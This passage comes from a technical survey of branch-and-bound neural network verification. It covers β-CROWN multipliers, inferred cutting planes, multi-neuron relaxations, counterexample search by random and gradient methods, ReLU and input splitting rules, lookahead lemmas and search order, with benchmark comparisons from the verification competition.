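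In the other case, z ≤ 0, the term is +β·z(x). The inner minimum is again over a plain box, so step 4 of CROWN still works. In the example, g − βz is 1 + s − βs, and its minimum over the square is 1 − 4|1 − β|. Setting β = 0 gives CROWN's −3, while β = 1 gives 1 and proves the property.

Each split gets its own β. For a ReLU deeper in the network, the program adds the term when the backward pass reaches that layer and carries it through the remaining substitutions. As with the slopes, any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop before it converges, and Wang and colleagues ran only 20 gradient steps. They proved that with l and u fixed, the best α and β give exactly the optimal value of the linear program with its split constraints. The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect contradictory combinations of splits.

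The table below compares the speed of two methods. Both used BaBSR, a rule from Bunel and colleagues, to choose the next ReLU to split. Each figure is an average over 100 CIFAR-10 properties, with a limit of one hour per property.

| Network | Linear programming: time, branches, timeouts | β-CROWN: time, branches, timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 s, 1,021, 36% | 226 s, 509,609, 6% |
| Wide | 2,871 s, 813, 49% | 118 s, 217,691, 3% |
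| Deep | 2,751 s, 401, 39% | 6.1 s, 205, 0% |

The speed-up over linear programming is about 10-fold on Base, 24-fold on Wide and 450-fold on Deep. Wang and colleagues took the linear programming times from earlier publications, so the hardware differs. They also ran a version of β-CROWN with a better splitting rule, which averaged 249, 178 and 47 seconds on the three networks using a single CPU core, and 118, 78 and 5.7 seconds using a graphics processor. The graphics processor therefore accounts for only part of the speed-up.

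### Constraints that join several ReLUs

Each triangle constrains only one ReLU. That was enough to prove y > −5 on the toy network because the two upper lines happened to cancel, but even the best bound from a linear program over triangles is generally below the true minimum. A tighter bound requires constraints that involve several ReLUs at once.

Such constraints can come from the search. Each unstable ReLU gets an indicator δ that is 1 when the ReLU passes its input on and 0 when it outputs 0. The inequalities r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ and r ≤ z − l(1 − δ) then describe the ReLU exactly. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle again. An extra inequality on the indicators, called a cutting plane or cut, can tighten this relaxation.

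BICCOS, the method that Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, introduced, derives cuts from regions that the verifier has already proved. Suppose the property holds wherever ReLUs 1 and 3 are both off. No counterexample can have both off, so every counterexample satisfies δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1, and the verifier can add this inequality to all its other regions without hiding a violation. In general, if the proved region has the ReLUs in a set P on and those in a set N off, the cut is

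Σ (i in P) δ_i − Σ (i in N) δ_i ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of ReLUs in P.

In the toy network, a cut restores the lost dependence between the two ReLUs. Both can be on only where s = 0, and y = 0 there, so the property is easy to prove in that region. This gives the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. Since r1 ≤ 4δ1 and r2 ≤ 4δ2, the cut implies that r1 + r2 ≤ 4 and therefore y ≥ −4. This last step does not rely on the two ReLUs receiving opposite inputs.

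Used directly, such cuts do nothing for the search tree that produced them. If the verifier first split on ReLU 1 and then, in the half where it is off, on ReLU 3, every remaining region has ReLU 1 or ReLU 3 on. All of them already satisfy δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1. Zhou and colleagues get round this in two ways:

- They shorten the cut. The program drops the splits that raised the lower bound least, keeps any whose multiplier is positive, and computes the bound again. If the region still holds, the cut needs fewer ReLUs and rules out more combinations, and the program tries to shorten it further.
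- They grow several shallow trees before the main search, each with different splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all of them. After a short time the program keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

They also search breadth-first, because regions near the root have fewer splits and so give shorter cuts.

An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a general-purpose solver for mixed integer programs, which treat the indicators as whole numbers. On large networks, that solver may find no cuts before time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tested networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters from two benchmarks of the 2024 competition. On the first benchmark, β-CROWN proved 119 properties with or without the solver's cuts, and BICCOS proved 125. On the second, β-CROWN proved 135 without the solver's cuts and 134 with them, and BICCOS proved 140. The gains were larger on smaller networks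 that are hard to verify. On one CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN proved 47.5% of properties without the solver's cuts and 49.0% with them, and BICCOS proved 54.5%. The average times were 6, 10 and 18 seconds, respectively. Zhou and colleagues attribute such increases to the harder properties that BICCOS adds to the average.

Cuts found during the search are not available when the verifier computes its first bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) tightens that bound with joint constraints on only two or three neurons from one layer. Earlier tools generate such constraints for nearly all neurons, which takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz choose the neurons using a score adapted from rules for choosing splits. They reason that a neuron worth splitting is one whose relaxation is too loose.

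For the chosen neurons, their program bounds sums and differences of the form

Σ ε_j(r_j − w_j·z_j) ≤ d,

where each ε_j is −1, 0 or 1 and w_j is the slope of a line from the ordinary relaxation. Two neurons give 4 useful sign patterns, three give 20 and four would give 72, which is why they stop at three. To find a small valid d, the program bounds the sum separately for every combination of the neurons' cases and keeps the weakest result. Linear programs then use the new constraints to improve the bounds on individual neurons. In their worked example the output must never be negative. DeepPoly, a bound propagation method of the same family as CROWN, puts the output between −0.15 and 40.1 and so fails narrowly. With eight joint constraints on two neurons, the range becomes 0.1 to 26.1 and the property holds.

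Shmuel and Katz built this partial method into Marabou and ran 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers, with a limit of 14,100 seconds each. The partial method solved 301 queries, Marabou with DeepPoly alone solved 202, and a version with joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved 94. They built that last version themselves, so its poor result may not apply to other tools. It also did best on one of the six networks, where it solved all 36 queries and the partial method solved 29. Much of the partial method's gain over DeepPoly comes from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, on which it solved 98 queries and DeepPoly solved 33. On many easy queries, DeepPoly alone was faster because the extra constraints were unnecessary.

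### Fewer regions or cheaper ones

The total time is roughly the number of regions multiplied by the time per region, and a tighter bound lowers the first while raising the second. Bunel and colleagues measured the time per region on 20 ACAS Xu properties:

| Method | Average time per region |
|---|---|
| BaBSB (input splits, all bounds rebuilt) | 1.81 s |
| reluBaB (ReLU splits, all bounds rebuilt) | 1.69 s |
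| Reluplex | 0.30 s |
| Planet | 0.0015 s |

The slow methods did best on these small networks. BaBSB solved 98.4% of the full set of 188 properties within one hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two. Comparing reluBaB with Planet is more informative, because both use the triangle relaxation and split on ReLUs. Planet is about a thousand times as fast per region, but reluBaB solved significantly more properties. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to reluBaB recomputing l and u, and therefore every triangle, after each split. The two programs also use different linear programming solvers, which could affect the comparison.

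In the toy network, rebuilding the triangles for a smaller region tightens the bound. In the upper-left quarter, where x1 is negative and x2 positive, s runs from −2 to 2. The triangles from the full square still give a lower bound of −4 on y there. Rebuilding them gives r1 ≤ (s + 2)/2 and r2 ≤ (−s + 2)/2, so y ≥ −2, which is exact. On real networks, Bunel and colleagues repeatedly shrank a box around the minimum. The bounds improved much more when rebuilt than when only the input limits changed, and the difference was larger on the deeper network.

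But rebuilding with linear programs requires solving up to two per unstable ReLU, one for l and one for u. On an image network with 4,804 ReLUs, a single linear program took more than 2 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds on a version with 1,226. In a preliminary test on easy image properties with a limit of 100 seconds, reluBaB solved none. BaBSR, which updates l and u with formulas that take little computation and uses a linear program only for the final bound, did best on these networks overall. The advice to rebuild after every split therefore applies where rebuilding is fast enough, and Bunel and colleagues themselves recommend deciding case by case. They also tried a compromise that recomputes bounds by linear programming only for the layer just before the split ReLU. On small networks whose neurons were strongly correlated, it beat both full rebuilding and BaBSR.

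Wang and colleagues spent even less time on each region. They found recomputing intermediate bounds at every split too slow even with β-CROWN, so they compute them once for the whole input region and afterwards change only those of the split ReLUs. On the Base network, this takes less than half a millisecond per branch, compared with 2.3 seconds for linear programming. The search needed 500 times as many branches as with linear programming but finished in a tenth of the time. On the two networks in the earlier table of single bounds, β-CROWN with splitting proved 70.5% of the digits in 21 seconds each and 46.5% of the photographs in 32 seconds each. Semidefinite programming, whose relaxation is usually tighter than a linear one, proved 43.4% and 32.8% and took more than 20 hours per image.

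The evidence suggests that loose, fast bounds on many regions work better for image networks. Tighter bounds are more worthwhile on the first region, because the verifier computes them once and can reuse them in every later region. The partial method of Shmuel and Katz runs only on the first region, since repeating it after each split would take too long. Similarly, on their small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time budget tightening intermediate bounds before the first split.

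## Testing points for a counterexample

If the lower bound for a region is zero or less, the bound can't prove that the property holds there, but the property may still hold. The verifier therefore picks an input at line 6 of the loop and runs the actual network on it at line 7.

### Spurious and real counterexamples

A relaxation may reach its minimum using ReLU outputs that the network can't produce for that input. For example, the property that y > −2.75 on the whole square is false. The triangle relaxation gives y ≥ −4, so the lower bound on the margin y + 2.75 is −1.25. A linear programming solver also returns an input where the relaxation reaches that minimum, which could be (2, −2). The sum s = x1 + x2 is 0 there, and the relaxation lets both ReLUs output 2, which makes y equal to −4. In the network, both ReLUs output 0, so y is 0 and the input satisfies the property. Such a point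 is a spurious counterexample because it violates the property only in the relaxation. The corner (2, 2) is a real counterexample because the network outputs −4 there.

A real counterexample has to lie in the original input region, and the network's output on it has to break the property. It doesn't have to lie in the piece that the verifier is working on. For example, after a split on a ReLU deep in the network, the relaxation may return an input that actually puts this ReLU in the opposite case from the one the piece assumes. If the network's output on that input breaks the property, the verifier can still return "violated".

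Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, work through an example on a small network. The lower bound on the margin is −2.1 on the first region, and the input that comes with it is spurious. Splitting a ReLU gives two parts with bounds of −2 and −1.8, and both inputs are again spurious. Splitting those gives four parts. The property holds on two of them, which each have a bound of 0.4. The third has a bound of −0.3 and a spurious input, and the fourth has a bound of −1.4 and a real counterexample. So a more negative bound doesn't make a violation more certain. The real counterexample was also in the first region, so a spurious input doesn't rule out a counterexample elsewhere in its region.

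Running the network on a proposed counterexample matters even when the solver is supposed to be exact. Bunel and colleagues gave a general-purpose optimisation solver the network's equations directly, and it returned several incorrect counterexamples on a set of collision-detection properties, some of which lie very close to the boundary between true and false. They counted a property as unsolved if the returned input was not a valid counterexample, even when the property was false.

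### Choosing the point

The simplest point to test is the centre of the region, which takes one run of the network. But for the photograph, the centre of the first region is the photograph itself, which the network labels correctly, so testing it can't find a counterexample. If the verifier then splits only on ReLUs, the input box and its centre stay the same. The toy network's output is highest at the centre of the square, which is why centre tests needed sixteen regions to disprove y > −2.75.

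Random points avoid this problem. The counterexamples to y > −2.75 fill two triangles that cover 9.8% of the square, so 30 random points have about a 95% chance of including one. Random points are much less effective when there are many inputs. Suppose the margin is a linear function of 3,072 pixel values with weights of a or −a, and each pixel can change by up to ε in either direction. The best corner of the box lowers the margin by 3,072aε. A uniformly random point typically changes it by only about 32aε, roughly 1% as much, because the effects of the pixels mostly cancel.

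A linear function on a box always has a minimum at a corner, and so does a concave function such as −|x1 + x2|. This is why testing (2, 2) disproves y > −2.75 on the first region. A box with n inputs has 2^n corners, which is 4 for the toy network and 32 for ACAS Xu, but far too many to test for the photograph. The minimum can also lie away from the corners. If the network computed |x1| instead, all four corners would give 2 and the centre would give 0.

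Computing the bound also gives the input that minimises the relaxation, so testing that input takes only one more run of the network. CROWN's last step is to minimise a linear function a·x + c over the box. The minimum is at the corner where each coordinate is at its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and at its highest if it is negative. On the whole toy square the coefficients are all 0, so every point is a minimiser. After one cut at x1 = 0, rebuilding the triangles for the left half gives y ≥ (s − 8)/3. This bound is lowest at s = −4, at the corner (−2, −2), where the network outputs −4. A verifier that tests minimisers therefore disproves y > −2.75 on the second region at the latest.

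Gradient-based search works on the network itself. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at a random point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin, which shows how the margin changes with each input.
3. Move every input a small step in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. If an input has left its range, put it back on the edge, then repeat from step 2.

On the toy network, a search that starts at (1, −0.5) and takes steps of 0.5 moves to (1.5, 0), then (2, 0.5), then (2, 1), where y is −3 and the property y > −2.75 fails. A search that starts at the centre would never move, because both ReLUs receive exactly 0 there and software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, which makes the gradient zero.

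A search can also get stuck at a point where the margin is positive but no small step lowers it, so tools restart it from other random points. If a share p of the starting points leads to a counterexample, k restarts all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%, that is 37% with 100 restarts and 0.004% with 1,000. The `attack` function in the toolbox ModelVerification.jl defaults to 100 restarts, according to Intelligent Control Lab's *Attacks*, and MathWorks uses the same number in an example for its MATLAB verifier. *Attacks* also documents PGD with a default of 100 steps, a one-step version called the fast gradient sign method, and a version that adapts the step size.

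### Testing before the loop, inside it, or both

If a search before the loop finds a counterexample, the verifier doesn't have to compute any bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how NNV first runs a simulation-guided search with a fixed number of samples. If that finds nothing, NNV computes sets that contain every possible output, starting with a loose approximation and moving to exact sets where possible. Agate, a new entrant in 2026, runs a simple attack and a branch-and-bound search in parallel.

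Inside the loop, Bunel and colleagues tested random points in each undecided region in their two input-splitting methods and reluBaB. In BaBSR, they tested the solution of the linear program that had produced the lower bound. They note that a heuristic is good enough for this step, because the output at any point in the region is a valid upper bound on the minimum. Zhang and colleagues also test the relaxation's minimiser in every region that remains unproved.

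In the branch-and-bound loop of Intelligent Control Lab's ModelVerification.jl, `check_inclusion` tests the branches that the bounds leave undecided. The separate `attack` function accepts either a whole problem or a network with an input set and an output set, so a user can also search the full region for a counterexample before any split.

A search with 100 restarts of 100 steps needs up to 10,000 gradient computations. Repeating it in every region would dominate the running time of a verifier like β-CROWN, which can bound a region in less than half a millisecond. It makes more sense to run a long search once at the start and a much faster test in each region.

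### How many violations the first search finds

SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, never splits a region. It runs PGD, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if both fail. Every counterexample it returns therefore comes from a search of the full region. The table compares it with the competition's winner, α-β-CROWN, on the 16 main-track benchmarks for which Ladner and colleagues list SuperSimple results.

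| Benchmark | Violations found by SuperSimple | Violations found by α-β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 662 | 662 |
| CORA (image classification) | 126 | 127 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 | 38 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 34 | 50 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 0 | 6 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 |
| nine others | 112 | 112 |
| total | 1,007 | 1,087 |

SuperSimple found 93% as many violations as α-β-CROWN. Most of these violations are in safeNLP, and without it the share falls to 81%. On the same 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple proved only 544 properties, while α-β-CROWN proved 1,607, so the lack of splitting and stronger bounds hurts its results far more on true properties than on false ones.

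Splitting may not account for the whole gap of 80 violations, because the running times on ACAS Xu suggest that α-β-CROWN also has a better first search. SuperSimple missed three of the first five violated instances in the results. α-β-CROWN found counterexamples for all three in less than half a second each, while its proofs on neighbouring instances took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. Another branch-and-bound verifier, Bright, found counterexamples for four of the five in about a third of a second each and needed 48.9 seconds for the fifth. Its first search probably failed on that one and the loop found the counterexample later, although the results don't record which stage found it.

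Zhang and colleagues report clearer cases of counterexamples being found late. They assembled 690 robustness problems on five image networks and adjusted ε for each image until their baseline verifier needed more than one region. The baseline's first test therefore found no counterexample on any problem, but later tests found counterexamples for some of them. The baseline tested only the relaxation's minimiser, though, and a gradient search might have found some of these counterexamples immediately.

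The type of search matters most when the counterexamples are in unusual places. Each SAT ReLU network encodes a logical formula, and its inputs range from 0 to 1. The property is written so that only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 can violate it, so all counterexamples are at corners of the input box and a random point has no chance of hitting one. SobolBox found 49 of the 50 violations using a mode for such problems that rounds its sample points to 0 or 1.

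SoundnessBench is the hardest case for PGD, because its designers hid counterexamples from that kind of search. SuperSimple found none of them, while α-β-CROWN found 45 and the runner-up, Vibecheck, found 39. The α-β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, so α-β-CROWN's count is weaker evidence than Vibecheck's.

### What a failed search leaves open

A failed search leaves the region's status "unknown", because a search can fail whether or not a counterexample exists. ml4acopf's designers adjusted their properties until a simple PGD search no longer found counterexamples, but competition entrants still found six. The designers of a benchmark of small vision transformers removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. No entrant found a violation among the 200 remaining instances. α-β-CROWN proved 123 of them, and another entrant, ACT, answered "holds"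 on all 200.

SobolBox bases its "holds" answers only on the outputs it has sampled. On cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks with only five inputs, the leading tools found 12 violations. SobolBox found 10 and received two penalties, which suggests it answered "holds" on the two it missed.

A test that finds no violation still gives an upper bound on the minimum margin. For the property y > −5, which holds, the margin is 5 at the centre of the square and 1 at the corner (2, 2). The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 1, so the minimum margin is exactly 1. The upper bound also shows how tight the lower bound has to be. If a tested point has a margin of 0.01, the verifier needs a lower bound within 0.01 of the true minimum to prove the property on that region.

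## Splitting undecided regions and choosing the next one

When a region's lower bound is too low to prove the property and the tested points satisfy it, the verifier splits the region at line 8 of the loop. It then picks one of the waiting regions at line 3. As long as the parts cover the region that was split, the verdict can't be wrong because of how the verifier splits or which region it picks, but a bad choice of either can make a run take hours instead of seconds.

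### Cutting an input range or fixing a ReLU

Input splitting divides the range of one input coordinate in half. If x_i runs from l to u, one part covers l to (l + u)/2 and the other covers (l + u)/2 to u, while the other coordinates keep their ranges. Both parts are boxes, so any bounding method that worked on the original region also works on them. Because each box is smaller, the verifier can also tighten the bounds on ReLU inputs in every layer.

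ReLU splitting divides a region by the sign of the input z to one unstable ReLU. The ReLU outputs z in the part where z ≥ 0 and 0 in the part where z ≤ 0, so the split removes its relaxation error. But the parts are no longer boxes, conditions from several splits can contradict each other, and the bounding method has to use each condition, as β-CROWN does with its multipliers.

As in the Reluplex run, one ReLU split can prove y > −5 on the toy network, because the second ReLU is off whenever the first is on. But the bounding method must account for this. Interval arithmetic that only raises the lower limit of the first ReLU's input to 0 still allows the second ReLU to reach 4, so its lower bound on y when the first ReLU is on stays at −8.

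Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving every input range once turns a box with n inputs into 2^n boxes, which means 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and a 925-digit number of boxes for the photograph. One ReLU can depend on thousands of pixels, so verifiers for image networks mostly split ReLUs. With few inputs, the choice between the two kinds of split may not matter much. On the ACAS Xu networks, Bunel and colleagues found only a small difference between halving the longest edge of the box and splitting the first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one.

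With either kind, a gap between the parts can produce a false "holds". Suppose rounding makes one part end at x1 = 0.33 and the other start at 0.34. An input with x1 = 0.335 lies in neither part, so no bound applies to it and no test reaches it. If only inputs in this gap violate the property, the queue empties and the program returns "holds". Using the same stored number for both edges prevents this.

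If the output always rises, or always falls, as one input increases, its extremes lie at the two ends of that input's range, so a violation in the middle would imply one at an end. ReluVal therefore checks only the two end values instead of splitting the range.

### Choosing which input to cut

Splitting a region along its longest edge takes almost no computation, but the choice of edge doesn't depend on the network. An input with a wide range may hardly affect the output, and changing an input's units can change which edge is longest.

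Wang, Pei and colleagues, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, describe how ReluVal estimates each input's influence from gradients:

1. While computing bounds, record the possible slopes of each ReLU: 0 if it is off, 1 if it is on, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is unstable.
2. Start from the last layer's weights and multiply backwards through these slopes and the earlier weights, using interval arithmetic. This gives a range for the gradient of the output with respect to each input.
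3. Multiply the largest absolute value in each range by the width of that input's range.
4. Halve the input with the largest product.

The example network has two inputs, a distance d from 4 to 6 and an angle a from 1 to 5. Its two ReLUs receive 2d + 3a and d + a, and the output is the first minus the second. The property requires an output of at most 20. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 27 − 5 = 22, which is too high to prove it. Both ReLUs are always on, so the gradient is 1 for the distance and 2 for the angle. Multiplying each gradient by the width of its input's range gives 2 for the distance and 8 for the angle, so the rule halves the angle's range. The upper bounds on the two parts are then 16 and 20, which proves the property. Halving the distance's range would have given upper bounds of 20 and 21 and left one part undecided.

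Implementations of this rule should follow the formula in the paper's text rather than the pseudocode. The pseudocode multiplies the width by the upper end of the gradient range without taking absolute values, so it would rank an input with a strongly negative influence last.

BaBSB, one of the two input-splitting methods of Bunel and colleagues, tries halving the region along each input in turn. It computes a fast lower bound on each half with one backward pass and keeps the lower of the two. It then cuts the input for which the kept bound is highest. In the example above, interval arithmetic could serve as the fast bound, and the rule would again choose the angle, because a worst case of 20 is better than 21. Choosing a cut takes two bounds per input, which is 10 for ACAS Xu and 6,144 for the photograph.

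The trials were worthwhile on the ACAS Xu properties, where BaBSB solved 98.4% in one hour, compared with Reluplex's 79.3% in two. BaBSB reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. Bunel and colleagues attribute a significant part of the gain to the choice of which input to split, the only difference between BaBSB and the longest-edge method, and the rest to better bounds. Some of the gap could also come from Reluplex's linear programming solver, which may be slower.

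### Scoring the ReLUs

A network can have thousands of unstable ReLUs, and computing two trial bounds for each would take too long. BaBSR replaces the trials with a score that estimates how much a split would raise the lower bound. A backward pass like CROWN's gives each ReLU's output a weight in the margin. Let v be that weight with its sign reversed, b the offset added in the ReLU's input, and t = u/(u − l) the slope of the triangle's upper line. The score is

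|min(t·v·b, (t − 1)·v·b) − t·l·max(v, 0)|.

The quantity −t·l is the height of the upper line at z = 0, where the triangle is loosest. When v is positive, v times this height is the amount by which the looseness lowers the bound. A split removes that looseness. The minimum is an estimate of how the contribution of b changes in the worse of two cases, with the ReLU off or on.

Suppose b = 0 and v = 1. A ReLU whose input runs from −4 to 4 scores 2, while one whose input runs from −1 to 9 scores 0.9. The rule therefore selects the ReLU whose input range is balanced around zero, unless the other's weight is more than about 2.2 times as large.

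One backward pass gives all the scores because Bunel and colleagues ignore the effect of a split on earlier layers. Computing that effect would need a separate pass for each ReLU. The estimated scores can be very inaccurate. On the toy network with the property y > −5, both ReLUs score 2, but splitting either one can't raise the bound of −4, which is already exact.

Bunel and colleagues also found that splits in the sparsest convolutional layer, whose weight matrix is mostly zeros, often did little to improve the bound. BaBSR splits in that layer only when the scores in the other layers are relatively small. At that point the scores are no longer a good guide, so they suggest choosing at random, with a preference for the other layers.

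Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the scores only to shortlist ReLUs. It then tries splitting each one, computes tighter bounds on the resulting parts, and chooses the ReLU with the best result. On the toy network, this test would show that neither split helps. FSB is the standard rule in α-β-CROWN.

### Looking more than one split ahead

A poor split near the top of the search tree can add a lot of computation, because the verifier may have to repeat much the same work in both halves. The lookahead method of Davis and colleagues, published in July 2026, therefore takes more time over the early splits. It tries each shortlisted ReLU, splits each resulting part once more using an ordinary rule, and scores the result. The verifier returns to its usual rule after the first five levels in Marabou or the first five rounds in α-β-CROWN. FSB is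 the special case that looks one split ahead and does so at every branching decision.

In Marabou, the score depends on how many other ReLUs a split settles. If it settles p in one part and q in the other, the score is

p·q/(p + q + 1).

Settling 9 in one part and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while settling 5 in each scores about 2.3. The even split scores higher because the verifier has to finish both parts. Davis and colleagues combine improvements in the bounds in a similar way for α-β-CROWN.

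Marabou shortlists ten ReLUs, which the Marabou paper describes as those whose case is most undecided. But the printed formula, max(u/l, l/u), is highest for the ReLUs with the most lopsided bounds, because the lower bound l is negative and the upper bound u is positive. Replacing the maximum with a minimum would match the description.

They report that lookahead solved up to 57% more instances. That figure matches one row of their Marabou results table, which compares the number of instances solved with and without lookahead for two base rules, BaBSR and the Marabou-specific pseudo-impact. The row is for BaBSR on the NAP benchmark, whose properties involve patterns of active neurons. Each instance had four CPU cores and 30 minutes.

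| Benchmark | Instances | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |
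| total | 2,355 | 1,192 | 1,228 | 1,174 | 1,201 |

Over all benchmarks, the gain is 3% with BaBSR and 2% with pseudo-impact. The NAP result also depends heavily on the depth parameter. When Davis and colleagues changed it from 5 to 4 or 6, the number of solved instances fell from 47 to 36, still 20% more than without lookahead.

In α-β-CROWN, lookahead replaced FSB for the first rounds and solved two more instances across six networks. On proofs that needed the loop, it saved an average of 15% to 24% of the time, depending on the network. A smaller gain would be expected in α-β-CROWN because FSB already looks one split ahead.

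On easy problems, lookahead takes more time than it saves. One NAP instance went from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, with nearly all of that time spent on lookahead. On a hard NN4Sys instance, however, 7 seconds of lookahead cut the time from 538 to 66 seconds.

### Facts that a trial split reveals

Trial splits can also settle ReLUs that the verifier hasn't split. Suppose it tries a split on ReLU 1 and finds that the input of ReLU 2 is at least 0.5 in one part and at least 0.2 in the other. The two parts cover the region, so the input of ReLU 2 is at least 0.2 throughout, and ReLU 2 is always on there. The verifier can keep this fact, called a lemma, even if it then splits a different ReLU. In Marabou, these lemmas cut the average time on NN4Sys from 148 to 115 seconds but had almost no effect on NAP.

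Davis and colleagues left the lemmas out of α-β-CROWN because its bounds can become looser after a split, which they thought made the lemmas unsound. But a looser bound is still valid, which is enough for the argument above. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, later proved that the lemmas follow from any sound bounds, and used the lemmas in both verifiers.

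Their program takes each unstable ReLU in turn, fixes it first on and then off, and computes quick bounds each time. If one case is impossible, the ReLU must always be in the other state. If fixing one ReLU settles a second, the program records the implication. On the toy network, it would find that the second ReLU is off whenever the first is on, which is equivalent to the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1.

During the search, a SAT solver (a program for true-or-false formulas) checks each region's combination of cases against these facts. If the combination contradicts the facts, the region contains no counterexample, and the verifier drops it without computing a bound. The facts also shorten cuts. For example, if ReLU 2 must be on whenever ReLU 1 is on, a cut that rules out both being on can be shortened to one that rules out ReLU 1 being on.

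In Marabou, the number of proofs rose from 102 to 137 on MNIST and from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu. α-β-CROWN, which already used BICCOS cuts, proved one to four more properties on each of four image benchmarks. On one of these, the average number of regions visited fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average time for a proof fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

### Splitting functions other than ReLU

Some networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid or tanh, which have no linear pieces. The verifier can still choose a point p and split a neuron into the cases z ≤ p and z ≥ p. Straight lines fit the curve more closely over each narrower range, but they never match it exactly, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron many times.

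For example, on the range from −2 to 2, the straight upper line for z² is the constant 4, which is 4 above the true value at z = 0. After a split at 0, the upper line on the right half is 2z, and the largest gap there is 1, at z = 1. Each further halving divides the largest gap by four.

A ReLU has an obvious cutting point at 0, but a smooth function generally doesn't. GenBaB (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a method for general non-linear functions, computes good cutting points in advance and looks them up during verification.

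Ugare and colleagues explain that splitting on sigmoid or tanh neurons makes the bounds more precise but doesn't make a verifier complete. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with 0, has two linear cases, so a verifier can split on it the same way as on ReLU. Input splitting works with any of these functions but becomes impractical with many inputs.

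### Which region to take next

The ten-line loop is breadth-first, so it takes the oldest region from the queue. A depth-first verifier takes the newest, so it follows one branch of splits to its end before returning to the others. Bunel and colleagues' verifier takes the region with the lowest bound. The order affects memory use, and with some orders the run may never end.

The order can change how many regions the verifier needs to find a counterexample, as it does for the false property y > −2.75 on the toy network. Suppose the verifier bounds and tests each part as soon as it creates it, with the same interval arithmetic, cuts and centre tests as in the earlier run. Breadth-first search finds a counterexample in the 16th region. Depth-first search finds one in the 8th if it always enters the lower or left part first. If it enters the upper-left quarter before the lower-left one, it first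 has to prove the property on that whole quarter and doesn't find a counterexample until the 14th region. Taking the lowest bound first also needs 16 regions if the verifier breaks ties by age, because all four quarters have a bound of −4.

For the true property y > −5, the verifier examines seven regions, whatever order it takes them in. Whether it drops or splits a region depends only on that region's bound, and the splitting rule determines the parts. The order therefore doesn't affect the search tree, and the verifier must visit the whole tree to prove the property. If a property is false, the verifier stops when it finds a counterexample, so a good order can let it skip almost all the other regions.

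This argument assumes that bounds and splits don't depend on what the verifier learned in other regions. Cuts and lemmas break that assumption.

Zhang and colleagues designed an order specifically for finding violations. Their verifier, Oliva, gives each undecided region the score

λ·depth/K + (1 − λ)·L/L_min,

where depth is the number of splits that led to the region, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, L is the region's lower bound, and L_min is the lowest such bound. A negative bound after many splits is more suspicious than one near the root, because less of it can be due to the relaxation. With their setting of λ = 0.5, though, depth does little more than break ties. On a network with 6,244 ReLUs, 50 splits add 0.004 to the score, while the bound can add up to 0.5.

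Oliva starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the part with the higher score until it reaches a region it hasn't split. A second version sometimes picks a part at random, often at first and less often later, so that a misleading score doesn't keep the search in one branch. In the small example whose first region had a bound of −2.1, Oliva splits the part with −2 before the part with −1.8 and reaches the counterexample two regions sooner than breadth-first search.

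Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 image problems, where its median speed-up over a breadth-first baseline was 2.2 and its largest was 81. The baseline used linear programming, so these figures don't show how Oliva compares with the fastest verifiers. The gain was in the violated instances, with a median speed-up of about 2.5 on one CIFAR-10 network and 3 on another, while proving that a property holds took about as long as with the baseline.

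The order probably doesn't account for all of Oliva's advantage. On one CIFAR-10 network, Oliva's greedy version solved 154 of 173 problems and the baseline solved 42. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, later ran Oliva on 100 problems for the same network, and 69 of its 79 verdicts were proofs. If the two problem sets are similar, most of the extra verdicts in the earlier test were also proofs, which a change of order alone can't produce. Oliva's implementation may differ from the baseline's in other ways.

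Ren and colleagues also compared Oliva with α-β-CROWN on 500 problems. Oliva found 44 violations and proved 284 properties, while α-β-CROWN found 7 violations and proved 364 properties. The two programs use different bounds, which could explain why Oliva proved fewer properties.

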